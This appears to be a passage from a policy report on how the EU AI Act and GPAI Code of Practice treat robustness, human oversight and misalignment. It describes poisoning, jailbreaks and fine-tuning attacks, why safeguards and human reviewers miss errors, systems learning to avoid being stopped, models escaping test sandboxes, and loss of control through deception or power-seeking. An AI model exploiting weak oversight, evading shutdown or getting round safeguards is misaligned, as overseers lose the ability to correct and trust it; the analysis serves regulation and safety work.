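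Researchers treat this as distribution shift caused by the system itself. The legal rule is narrower. It applies to biased outputs, so it is doubtful whether it covers a loop that makes the sorter equally worse for everybody. It also applies only to systems that continue to learn, which clearly includes a sorter that updates itself every night. It is less clear whether the rule covers one that stays fixed until its maker issues a retrained version each year, though the loop works the same way but more slowly. A sorter that never learns can still change its future inputs by discouraging some people from applying. For those cases, a regulator would have to rely on the general duty of resilience or the Act's other rules about bias.

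### Attacks on high-risk systems

Paragraph 5 deals with cybersecurity, and here the drafters borrowed directly from machine learning. Systems must withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to change how a system is used, what it produces or how well it works. Where appropriate, the technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for the following:

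- *Data poisoning*, in which an attacker manipulates the training data. The face-recognition lock that opens for a particular piece of jewellery is an example.
- *Model poisoning*, in which the attacker tampers with a ready-made component that the developer uses in training. This matters to companies that build products on other firms' models.
- *Adversarial examples* or *model evasion*, meaning inputs designed to make the model err. These correspond to the changes δ in the definition above.
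- *Confidentiality attacks*, which extract information, for example about whether a particular person's record was in the training data. A system can leak such information while answering every question correctly, so this is a privacy problem more than one of robustness.
- *Model flaws*, which have no clear counterpart in research. A flaw is a weakness that an attacker may exploit, and almost any failure of a model could count as one.

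The 41 per cent result seems to belong under adversarial examples, but the first sentence of the paragraph refers to "unauthorised" third parties. A job applicant has every right to send in her CV, so she may not be unauthorised even if she worded it to fool the sorter. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 76* instead refers to "malicious third parties". That describes a cheat better, but it excludes an applicant who reworded her CV on a careers adviser's instructions, even though her wording and its effect on the sorter may be identical to the cheat's.

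Even if the result counts, it isn't a breach by itself. Article 15 only requires measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and these can include detection. The company might argue that a filter catches most suspicious wording before it reaches the sorter. This would be a fair argument, because Article 15 applies to the whole system, while the formal definition is usually applied to a model on its own. The filter would then need its own test against applicants who know it is there.

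Article 15 can therefore cover all three results, but it sets no minimum score for any of them. The declaration of accuracy in paragraph 3 is easiest to satisfy by reporting the most favourable result.

### The line between robustness and cybersecurity

The Act splits what researchers call robustness in two. Paragraph 4 covers roughly what Nolte and colleagues call non-adversarial robustness, while resistance to attack comes under cybersecurity. The example of the applicant with the careers adviser shows that the two can be hard to tell apart, because the difference depends on someone's intent and the sorter receives only the text.

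Whether a problem is classed as robustness or cybersecurity has legal consequences. The Commission's duty to encourage measurement methods expressly covers accuracy and robustness but does not name cybersecurity, which would have to fall under the phrase "any other relevant performance metrics". The label also affects how a company can prove compliance. Under *Recital 77* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a high-risk system that meets the EU's general cybersecurity rules for digital products should count as meeting the Act's cybersecurity requirements, but not its robustness or accuracy requirements. The company with the CV sorter would therefore have a reason to call the 41 per cent a cybersecurity problem and comply through the general rules, while a regulator who wanted more evidence would have a reason to call it a robustness problem.

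### General-purpose models

The duties for the most capable general-purpose models do not use the word "robustness". The closest duties in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* are adversarial testing and adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Testing should take place above all before release, and under the European Commission's *Recital 114*, either the provider's own staff or independent outsiders may do it.

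Article 55 requires adversarial testing only for identifying and mitigating systemic risks. A provider must look for ways to make its model fail, but the model doesn't have to withstand a given share of the attempts. Nolte and colleagues found no duty of non-adversarial robustness in the article. For example, it doesn't specifically address a model that becomes unreliable when hospital staff write their notes in an unfamiliar style.

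The duty to mitigate systemic risks arguably covers it indirectly, and the Code of Practice gives this reading some support. Its Safety and Security chapter (European Commission, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025) lists "lack of performance reliability" among the possible sources of systemic risk that signatories must consider when they identify risks. A model that controlled much of a power grid and failed in unusual weather would surely pose a systemic risk. Errors in the hospital notes probably wouldn't, unless they spread widely enough to have a significant impact on the EU market. So the gap that Nolte and colleagues describe is real, but it is narrower for failures that could become disasters.

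A company that builds a high-risk product on another firm's model must still meet Article 15. It can test the finished product, but Marino's closed-box problem applies again if the weakness is inside the model.

### Safeguards under adversarial pressure

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models. The chapter goes well beyond the Act on resistance to attack. Measure 5.1 commits signatories to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives two examples. They are *jailbreaking*, which means wording requests so that a model gives help it should refuse, and *fine-tuning attacks*, in which someone trains the model further to remove its refusals.

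Here the safeguard has to be robust, whereas Article 15 is about the product's performance. The formal definition still works if *L* equals 1 when the model gives dangerous help and 0 when it doesn't. The set Δ then contains every way of asking for that help and, for models that anyone can download, every way of retraining the model. The measure also requires signatories to consider how they release a model, because a filter on a company's own servers offers no protection once people run the model on theirs.

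Several other parts of the chapter support the measure:

- Signatories must test their safeguards with state-of-the-art techniques, and more thoroughly where the decision that a risk is acceptable depends on them. They must consider whether anyone has circumvented the safeguards and how likely they are to weaken in future.
- They must leave a safety margin for the possibility that safeguards fail. A developer can't simply judge a model acceptable on the assumption that its filter always works.
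- Their reports to the AI Office must describe the safeguards and their limitations, and compare the risks with safeguards in place against the risks when testers draw out the model's full abilities.

If the risks aren't acceptable, signatories to the Code must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, or strengthen its safeguards, and then assess it again before proceeding. This commits them to reducing the problem, which Article 55 requires only in general terms. The commitment is limited to systemic risks, so it covers a jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon but not one that produces merely rude text. The Code sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", and signatories define their own measurable tiers of risk.

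Data poisoning gets less attention. The Code lists "checking training data for indications of tampering" as a security measure against insider threats, but outsiders can also poison a model by planting bad examples on a public website for developers to collect. The entire security commitment also stops applying if a model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little, but it makes less sense for poisoning, because a weaker model is no harder to poison. For exempt models, poisoning would be covered only by signatories' general duties to assess and reduce systemic risk.

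The Code also separates safety from security differently than Article 15 does. Its security commitment covers unauthorised access, release and theft, while jailbreaking comes under safety. An input worded to manipulate a CV sorter is therefore a cybersecurity matter under Article 15, but the Code treats the same technique as a safety matter when it is used on a general-purpose model.

### How well current safeguards hold

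Developers don't claim that their safeguards are secure against every attack. In its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, discusses safeguards that aim to keep dangerous knowledge or abilities out of a model. A developer can filter the training data, make the model "unlearn" particular knowledge after training, or train a new model on selected outputs of an old one. In principle, this should resist attacks better than teaching a model to refuse, since attackers can't extract knowledge the model doesn't have.

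But according to the Frontier Model Forum, researchers are still studying how well these methods work, and people can get round them by restoring the knowledge through further training or by supplying it while the model is in use. The Forum's members have an interest in presenting their safeguards well, which makes the admission more credible. However, the admission doesn't include how often the methods fail, which an authority would need to know to decide whether a safeguard is "sufficiently" robust.

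In 2026, models broke into outside computers while being tested. These incidents show that the isolation of a test environment can fail, but not how often it does. They are even weaker evidence of how often refusals and filters fail, because those are different safeguards.

A low failure rate can mislead, because attackers can try again. Suppose a filter stops 99 harmful requests in 100 and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent, and after 300 attempts it is about 95 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from their failures, which raises the chance of success, though a company that watches for repeated attempts can lower it by closing the account. The Code lists monitoring of inputs and vetting of users as possible safeguards, but both work only while the company controls access.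 An authority that judged a filter by its average success on a fixed list of requests would learn little about how well it stops a persistent attacker.

### The five questions applied to robustness

| Question | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Is it named? | Yes for attacks; changed conditions only in general words | Yes for attacks; unreliability only in the Code, as a possible source of risk |
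| Must someone assess it? | Yes, against thresholds the provider sets | Yes for attacks; otherwise only where it could lead to systemic risk |
| Must someone reduce it? | Yes, as far as is "possible" or "appropriate" | Only as far as systemic risk requires |
| Is there a test with a pass mark? | No | No |
| Can an authority enforce it? | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes for Article 55, since August 2026; the Code itself binds nobody |

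The missing pass mark is the weakest point in both columns. European standards may eventually supply test methods, and Chinese rules already set numerical pass marks for some tests of generative AI. Until Europe has similar pass marks, an authority could easily win a case against a provider that ran no tests, but would find it much harder to win against the maker of the CV sorter, who ran all three, published the 92 per cent, disclosed the other two results and called them appropriate.

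## Human oversight

Even robust systems make mistakes, and the AI Act relies on people to catch many of them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after a provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems. Article 14 sets out what providers must do, while Article 26 covers the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer that buys a CV sorter.

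### What providers and deployers must do

Providers must design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. A provider can build them into the system, where technically feasible, or specify them for the deployer to carry out. For example, the provider of a CV sorter might add a screen that shows why an applicant was rejected, and tell employers to have a recruiter review the rejections.

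The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly, for example with the help of explanation tools;
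- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

An extra rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this rule for police and border authorities.

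Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision. Researchers distinguish a human *in the loop*, who takes part in each decision, from a human *on the loop*, who watches the system and steps in when necessary. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) places Article 14 in the on-the-loop group and contrasts it with the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" and so seems to call for a human in the loop. A human on the loop can protect people better than a clerk in the loop who signs every rejection without reading it.

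Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. But the article leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and it doesn't limit, for example, how many CVs an employer may ask a recruiter to review in an hour.

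This division of duties is poorly suited to preventing automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, and that this does not adequately address design and context as causes. The provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides whether the recruiter has time to act on it. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect authorities to find the awareness requirement hard to enforce.

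Deployers' duties start on the same postponed dates as providers' duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Until late 2027, according to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), only contracts between companies can settle whether a human fallback is real, and even they may not.

### Enabling people to oversee is different from checking that they succeed

Suppose a recruiter has read the CV sorter's manual, sees a warning about automation bias every morning, has the authority to overrule the sorter and can reach a working stop button, but still approves every wrong rejection. The provider has arguably done all five things on Article 14's list, because the article requires it to enable her to oversee the sorter. The employer can point to her training and authority.

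An authority could argue that a recruitment system whose errors nobody catches breaches the first paragraph of Article 14, which requires that people can oversee a system "effectively". It would then have to say how many errors a recruiter must catch, and the article gives no figure. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists the standards that are missing for judging whether oversight is effective, whether overseers recognise automation bias and whether they understand a system's limits well enough. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a guideline on Article 14, but a guideline can't change what the article requires.

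If trained people with good tools nearly always caught errors, the lack of a measure would hardly matter.

### Experiments on whether overseers catch errors

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

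The participants were qualified people doing their own job, so competence clearly isn't enough for effective oversight. But the figures don't carry over directly to hospitals, because the researchers simulated the AI, and a real product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would probably lose its users' trust.

Other medical studies had similar results. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also says that explanations of the AI's output do not reliably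 reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. This is a problem for Article 14, which gives interpretation tools as an example of how overseers can understand an output correctly.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to pay back. One group of professionals had no AI, a second had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured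 men and Germans.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic one might lead to discrimination. They had favoured women and Germans without AI, but discriminated against women and Italians with the generic AI. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

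Automation bias alone doesn't explain this. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals picked the recommended applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow advice from a machine. The professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. Article 14 includes a warning to overseers about relying on a system too much, but none about overriding it for bad reasons.

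The experiment also paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, not how fairly they chose. Most of them would have earned more by always following either AI. An employer that rewarded fair decisions might get better results. However, participants said in follow-up interviews that they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, so the incentive may have been realistic.

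People sometimes follow an AI's advice even when it is biased. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* covers a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five candidates to interview, with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices tended to reproduce the bias.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. Participants were told in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

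The researchers obtained results for 71 tasks with hidden defects. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them (39 per cent) and missed it in 43. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer would therefore learn very little by asking its overseers whether they were sure. Time spent was a better indicator, since participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

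A visible failure in one task helped participants fix a hidden defect in the next, but the effect may not have lasted. They fixed the defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after the failure, and in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks differed in difficulty. Feedback may also help in training overseers. After participants saw how their solutions to the first three tasks had done, their success rate rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, though some of that may simply be practice.

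Oversight sometimes works outside the laboratory. The Parliament Magazine mentions operators who took over from self-driving cars in time and British child welfare experts who corrected bad algorithmic advice. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most of the discussion rests on controlled studies of artificial tasks or on theory, and researchers are only beginning to examine what overseers do at work. So nobody knows how often overseers in an office or a hospital usually catch errors, but the experiments show that a provider can't assume the rate is high.

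### Conditions for effective oversight

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a framework that helps explain these failures. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, a measure of results that Article 14 lacks. Good monitoring requires that information about possible faults is available, that overseers are able to notice it, and that they interpret it correctly. Intervention also requires that overseers are able to act, which includes being willing to, and that an action that would help is feasible.

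Human oversight failed at different points in the two experiments. In the programming study, the code contained the defect, but the passing checks gave participants little reason to look for it. In the hiring study, the researchers had given participants the crucial information in advance, and participants could choose the other applicant without effort. The main thing they lacked was a reason to do so, and they also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

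Article 14 covers information and the formal power to act fairly well. It does less to address willingness and time, which depend on the employer. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. An employer with such targets could argue that its recruiters have all the authority they need, and a regulator would have to respond that the recruiters lack the "necessary support".

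### How many errors get past a reviewer

Let *N* be the number of outputs, *e* the share that are wrong and *d* the reviewer's detection rate, meaning the share of wrong outputs that she catches. Then

errors that pass = *N* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose an improved CV sorter makes 10,000 decisions a month and gets 1 per cent of them wrong. A recruiter reviews every decision and catches 40 per cent of the errors, close to the rate in the programming study. These numbers are invented, and the programming study measured a quite different task. Of the sorter's 100 errors, the recruiter would catch 40 and miss 60. She would find only one mistake in every 250 CVs, so her attention would very likely wander at times.

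She will also sometimes overturn correct decisions. If she overturns 1 per cent of the 9,900 correct decisions, she adds 99 errors.

| Review | Errors that pass | Right decisions overturned | Wrong decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Catches 40%, overturns 1% of right decisions | 60 | 99 | 159 |
| Catches 80%, overturns 1% of right decisions | 20 | 99 | 119 |
| Catches 40%, overturns 0.1% of right decisions | 60 | about 10 | about 70 |

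When a system is usually right, a reviewer who doubles her detection rate can still do more harm than good, because she may introduce more errors than she catches. If the system is wrong in about 1 per cent of cases and she catches 40 per cent of those errors, she can overturn at most about 4 in every 1,000 correct decisions before she adds more errors than she removes. The comparison changes if one kind of error does more harm than the other. For example, a doctor who orders 99 unnecessary scans and catches 40 missed tumours has probably done well.

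A second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If two recruiters each miss 60 per cent of the sorter's 100 errors independently, 36 errors get past both. But some errors are harder to see than others. In the programming study, the success rate ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. Suppose that half of the sorter's errors are easy and half are hard, and that each recruiter catches 75 per cent of the easy ones and 5 per cent of the hard ones. Each recruiter still catches 40 per cent on average, but about 3 easy errors and 45 hard ones get past both, or 48 in total. The two-person rule for identifying people at a distance has the same weakness if the same pair of faces looks alike to both people.

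A better approach is to direct the recruiter's attention to the CVs the sorter is uncertain about. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into a checklist for employers and providers. Two of its questions are whether the system can recognise high uncertainty and decline to answer, and whether overseers are alerted when that happens. If most of the sorter's errors were among 500 uncertain CVs, the recruiter could spend much longer on each of them. This wouldn't help with errors the sorter makes with high confidence.

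None of the results in the table would settle whether the provider had complied with Article 14.

### The stop function

For a CV sorter, the stop button is the simplest of the five items, because the CVs can wait in a queue once the sorter stops. The requirement to halt "in a safe state" is harder to meet for some other systems. A self-driving car that stops in the fast lane is not in a safe state. An agent may not be in one either if a recruiter interrupts it after it has sent half of the rejection letters and cancelled all of the interviews.

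Safe interruptibility, a research problem in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, concerns systems that learn to avoid being stopped because stopping lowers their score. Article 14 doesn't mention this possibility, but it probably covers any system that can disable its own stop button, whatever the cause, because overseers would hardly be "enabled" to stop such a system. The article doesn't specifically require providers to test for this behavior. Pressing the button ten times in a demonstration shows that the wiring works. To find out whether the system has learned to avoid being stopped, a provider would have to test it in situations where an interruption lowers its score.

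A stop button is also useless until somebody sees a reason to press it, and for some systems that is the main problem.

### Scalable oversight

The recruiter who misses 60 errors could have caught them, because she can judge a CV. More time, better training or a clearer screen might raise her detection rate. Scalable oversight deals with cases where these remedies aren't enough, because the overseer can't judge the work or can't keep up with it.

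Suppose the employer replaces the CV sorter with an agent that searches for candidates, writes to them, scores their replies and books interviews. The agent takes 600 steps an hour, and the recruiter needs 30 seconds to check each one, so she can check only 120 an hour, a fifth of the total. Even if she caught every error in the steps she checked, 80 per cent of all errors would get through. With her detection rate of 40 per cent, 92 per cent would. The employer could slow the agent to her pace, but would then lose most of the benefit of using it.

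Now suppose the agent also writes its own program for ranking candidates. The recruiter can't read code, so an extra hour with the program won't help her. The employer could hire a programmer, but as agents take on more expert work, it becomes harder to find anyone who can check it, and at some point there may be nobody. Researchers have proposed using a second AI model to look for faults, or splitting the work into pieces small enough for a person to judge. It is not yet clear how far either method can be trusted.

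Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents make both problems worse. Agents produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than users can review them. Users who are repeatedly asked for permission stop paying attention to what they approve ("approval fatigue"). An agent's summary of its work can also be misleading, so reading it is no substitute for checking the steps. Over time, people who rely on agents lose the skills needed to supervise them.

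The paper also warns of a feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's reactions to their outputs. If tired users approve poor work, training can reward the model for producing more of it, turning a failure of oversight into a misspecified objective. This is a position paper, so it makes the danger plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

Article 14 does not distinguish between an overseer who is inattentive and one who faces an impossible task. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the usual models of oversight assume a classifier that hands its output to a person. Article 14's wording fits that picture because it refers to interpreting and overriding an output. Article 14 also applies only to high-risk systems, which include the recruitment agent but generally not an agent that writes code for an online shop. Separate duties apply to the most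 capable general-purpose models, and loss of control is among the listed risks, but those duties don't require anyone to enable a particular person to check a particular agent's work.

For the recruitment agent, the article supports two readings. On the strict reading, the provider may not sell the agent for this use if people can't oversee it effectively, because the first paragraph makes no exception for systems that nobody can oversee. The lenient reading relies on later qualifications, which require providers to build in measures only "when technically feasible" and to enable overseers only "as appropriate and proportionate". On this reading, the best oversight currently available is enough, even if it catches only 8 per cent of the errors.

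The strict reading fits the first paragraph better, and the article also requires oversight to match a system's level of autonomy. Authorities will probably start closer to the lenient reading, because the strict one could ban many useful agents. As a compromise, the agent could search and draft freely but need approval before rejecting anyone. The recruiter would then have fewer decisions to check, and she would be able to judge them.

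Providers could also give the human overseer a second AI model as an assistant. Article 14 of the EU AI Act allows this, but it requires oversight by "natural persons", so the assistant can't replace the overseer. An overseer who simply accepts the assistant's verdict still has automation bias, but toward the assistant instead of the system being overseen.

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires anyone to do research on scalable oversight or to prove that overseers catch a given share of errors. The testing of high-risk systems required by Article 9 could include trials with real overseers, but the provider chooses the measures and thresholds. A proposal published in The Parliament Magazine would have the Act make tests of human oversight compulsory. In a simple test, the provider could plant known errors among real outputs and count how many the overseers find, much as Dissanayake and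 colleagues did. For expert work, the test could use problems whose answers specialists know but the overseers don't. This kind of test wouldn't work for problems that the specialists can't solve either.

### Oversight as one layer among several

Defenders of the Act can reply that this criticism expects too much of one article. Gaube and colleagues describe human oversight as one layer of a larger risk management system, because it can't deal with every risk. Article 14 has a similar role, since it is aimed particularly at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements have been applied. If robustness measures cut the sorter's errors from 100 to 10, a recruiter with the same detection rate misses 6.

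Oversight can also cover many decisions together. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from *systemic* oversight, in which developers look at results over days or weeks, and from oversight by compliance officers. A recruiter who reads one CV at a time may never notice that the sorter shortlists one group less often than another, but adding up the month's decisions can reveal it. Gaudeul and colleagues also recommend regular monitoring of AI-assisted decisions for bias. Under Article 26, deployers must monitor the system's operation and keep its logs, so they should have much of the data they need for this.

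The vagueness of "effectively" can also be an advantage. Providers must take account of the state of the art, so the standard can rise as methods improve. If the law fixed a detection rate of 40 per cent, that rate would soon look either impossible or far too low.

This reply works well for the CV sorter, but it is weaker where providers or authorities treat human oversight as a reason to accept less from the other layers. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) quotes Ben Green, who argued that people can't perform the oversight that policies expect of them, and that such policies make governments' use of faulty algorithms look legitimate. He would rely mainly on institutions to oversee algorithms. Gaube and colleagues also worry that companies will blame individual overseers for failures they had no real chance of preventing.

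The other layers matter even more for agents. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many agents work together, and suggest that such systems may need containment, with limits developers set before deployment. A provider could count these limits among the measures it builds into the system under Article 14, but the article doesn't expressly require them.

### The five questions applied to human oversight

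| Question | The overseer can judge the work | The overseer can't judge it or keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Is it named? | Yes, including automation bias and the stop function | No, only the general duty of effective oversight applies |
| Must someone assess it? | Partly: providers must identify suitable measures, but nobody must measure how many errors overseers catch | Only under the same general duty |
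| Must someone reduce it? | Yes, through design, training, authority and support | Unclear: the strict reading keeps the system off the market, while the lenient one accepts the best available oversight |
| Is there a test with a pass mark? | No | No, and researchers have no agreed test to offer |
| Can an authority enforce it? | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028, most easily where tools, training or authority are missing | From the same dates, but only for high-risk systems, and a breach would be hard to prove |

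## Goal misspecification and misaligned behaviour

The rules on robustness and human oversight mostly do not address whether a system has the right objective. A CV-screening tool can withstand attacks and have an alert recruiter checking its output, yet still be optimised for something nobody wanted. For high-risk systems, the AI Act focuses on harm to people and lets the provider choose the training objective. For the most capable general-purpose models, a recital and the Code of Practice explicitly mention alignment, but how far the rules cover it depends largely on a few optional words in the Code.

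### A CV tool trained on past hires

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and advertises it as a way to find the people who will do a job best. The company trained the tool on an employer's old files to predict which applicants the recruiters had hired. The tool therefore estimates P(hired | CV), the chance that a recruiter would have hired the person with that CV, but to serve its advertised purpose it should estimate P(good at the job | CV).

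In a hypothetical example, a hiring tool correctly predicts recruiters' past decisions for 92 of 100 applicants. As a trial, the employer hires 100 people from the top half of the tool's ranking and 100 from the bottom half. A year later, 61 of the first group and 58 of the second are doing well. The tool ranks confidently written CVs highly because the old recruiters liked them, but confident writing has little to do with the work, so this is a case of goal misspecification. It is hard to fix because employers have no performance data on the applicants their recruiters turned down.

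The European Commission's *Article 9* sets out the Act's general duty of risk management. It requires providers to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use a system for its intended purpose. Providers must also evaluate risks from foreseeable misuse and those found through monitoring after sale. A misspecified objective causes harm even when customers follow the instructions, so it counts as a risk of intended use. This helps address misspecification, because the duty to adopt targeted measures refers only to risks of intended use.

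However, the article applies only if the objective threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. If the previous recruiters discriminated against women, a tool that predicts their decisions will probably do the same, and the provider must address this. The article is harder to apply to a tool that rewards confident writing. Such a tool treats some applicants unfairly, but probably not in a way that discrimination law recognises, and the main problem is that the employer has bought a bad product.

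Article 9 comes closest to regulating the training objective in its testing rules, which require metrics and thresholds appropriate to the intended purpose. An authority could make a good argument that predicting past hires is the wrong metric for a tool that is supposed to find good workers, but that argument would only apply to the test. A provider could still train the tool to predict past hires if it then tested it on job performance. This is arguably the right approach, because an odd objective does no harm if the resulting tool works.

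Article 10 requires training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative in view of the intended purpose. The provider must also set out its assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. Here, the assumption is that the recruiters hired the best applicants. Writing this down would probably raise doubts about it, but the article doesn't expressly require the provider to test it. Article 15 adds little because it requires appropriate accuracy without specifying what the tool must be accurate about, so the provider can report the 92 per cent figure in the instructions.

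The Act's definitions distinguish an AI system's objectives from its intended purpose. As reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 9 Risk management system*, they describe an AI system as working towards "explicit or implicit objectives", and its intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Recital 12 states that the two may differ. Annex IV lists what the system is designed to optimise for among the contents of the technical documentation. An inspector could therefore find both the objectives and the intended purpose in the provider's files, but no article requires the provider to explain the difference.

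A provider could also remove the mismatch without changing the system by describing its purpose more narrowly, for example as "ranking applicants by similarity to previous hires". Sales materials count towards the intended purpose, so this works only if the provider also stops advertising that the system finds the best workers. Employers would then at least have an accurate description of the product.

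### Misalignment in recital 110 and the Code

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't mention misalignment. Recital 110 does include unintended problems of control relating to "alignment with human intent" among its examples of systemic risk. The recital isn't binding, but it gave the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice a basis for addressing misalignment.

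The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits each signatory to writing a safety framework and assessing its models throughout their lifecycle, with a full assessment before release (Commitment 1). Commitments 2 to 5 set out the steps of the full assessment, from identifying risks to adding safeguards.

When signatories identify risks, they must consider possible causes, including the ten propensities listed in Appendix 1.3.2. Among these are misalignment with human intent, misalignment with human values, power-seeking, harmful resistance to goal modification (resisting people's attempts to change what the model pursues) and "lawlessness" (acting without reasonable regard for legal duties and other people's interests). Signatories don't have to treat every propensity as a risk in its own right. For example, a model that sometimes departs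 from its users' wishes in harmless ways is misaligned but may pose no systemic risk.

### Loss of control as a legal category

Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must identify under Appendix 1.4, whatever their own analysis suggests. The other three, which include cyberattacks, mainly concern what people could do with a model, whereas loss of control can happen even if nobody intends harm.

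The Code defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An authority therefore doesn't have to prove anything about the model's goals, which is sensible because researchers can't yet determine those goals reliably. The Code does list misalignment, deception and power-seeking among the possible origins of loss of control, along with abilities such as self-replication. The glossary similarly defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others.

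Readers could disagree over what "reliably" means. On a narrow reading, people lose control when they can't stop or correct a model at all, for example because it has copied itself onto computers they can't reach. On a broad reading, they have already lost some control if the model regularly ignores instructions, since they can no longer reliably direct it. The text supports the broad reading because it lists directing, modifying and shutting down as alternatives.

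A signatory that adopted the narrow reading could report a low risk for a model that often exceeds its instructions but always stops when told to. Even on the broad reading, the risk must meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, which means it must be specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. An agent that ignores one customer's instructions doesn't meet that definition by itself.

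### From evaluation to safeguards

Once a signatory has identified a risk, Measure 3.2 requires state-of-the-art evaluations of the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Affordances are the tools and resources a model can use. The "and/or" seems to let a signatory test what a model can do without testing what it tends to do. That omission is harder to defend because evaluations must also include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour, and Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of the probability of harm. A signatory can say little about the probability of losing control of a model without a view on how it tends to behave, although the Code accepts a word such as "moderate" as an estimate.

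Measure 4.1 requires measurable *risk tiers*, levels of risk that signatories use to decide whether a model is acceptable. Signatories must define the tiers by capabilities, and "may additionally incorporate model propensities". They may use other criteria for risks that tiers don't suit, except for the four specified risks. Capability tiers are therefore compulsory for loss of control, which is one of the four and probably the risk for which propensities matter most.

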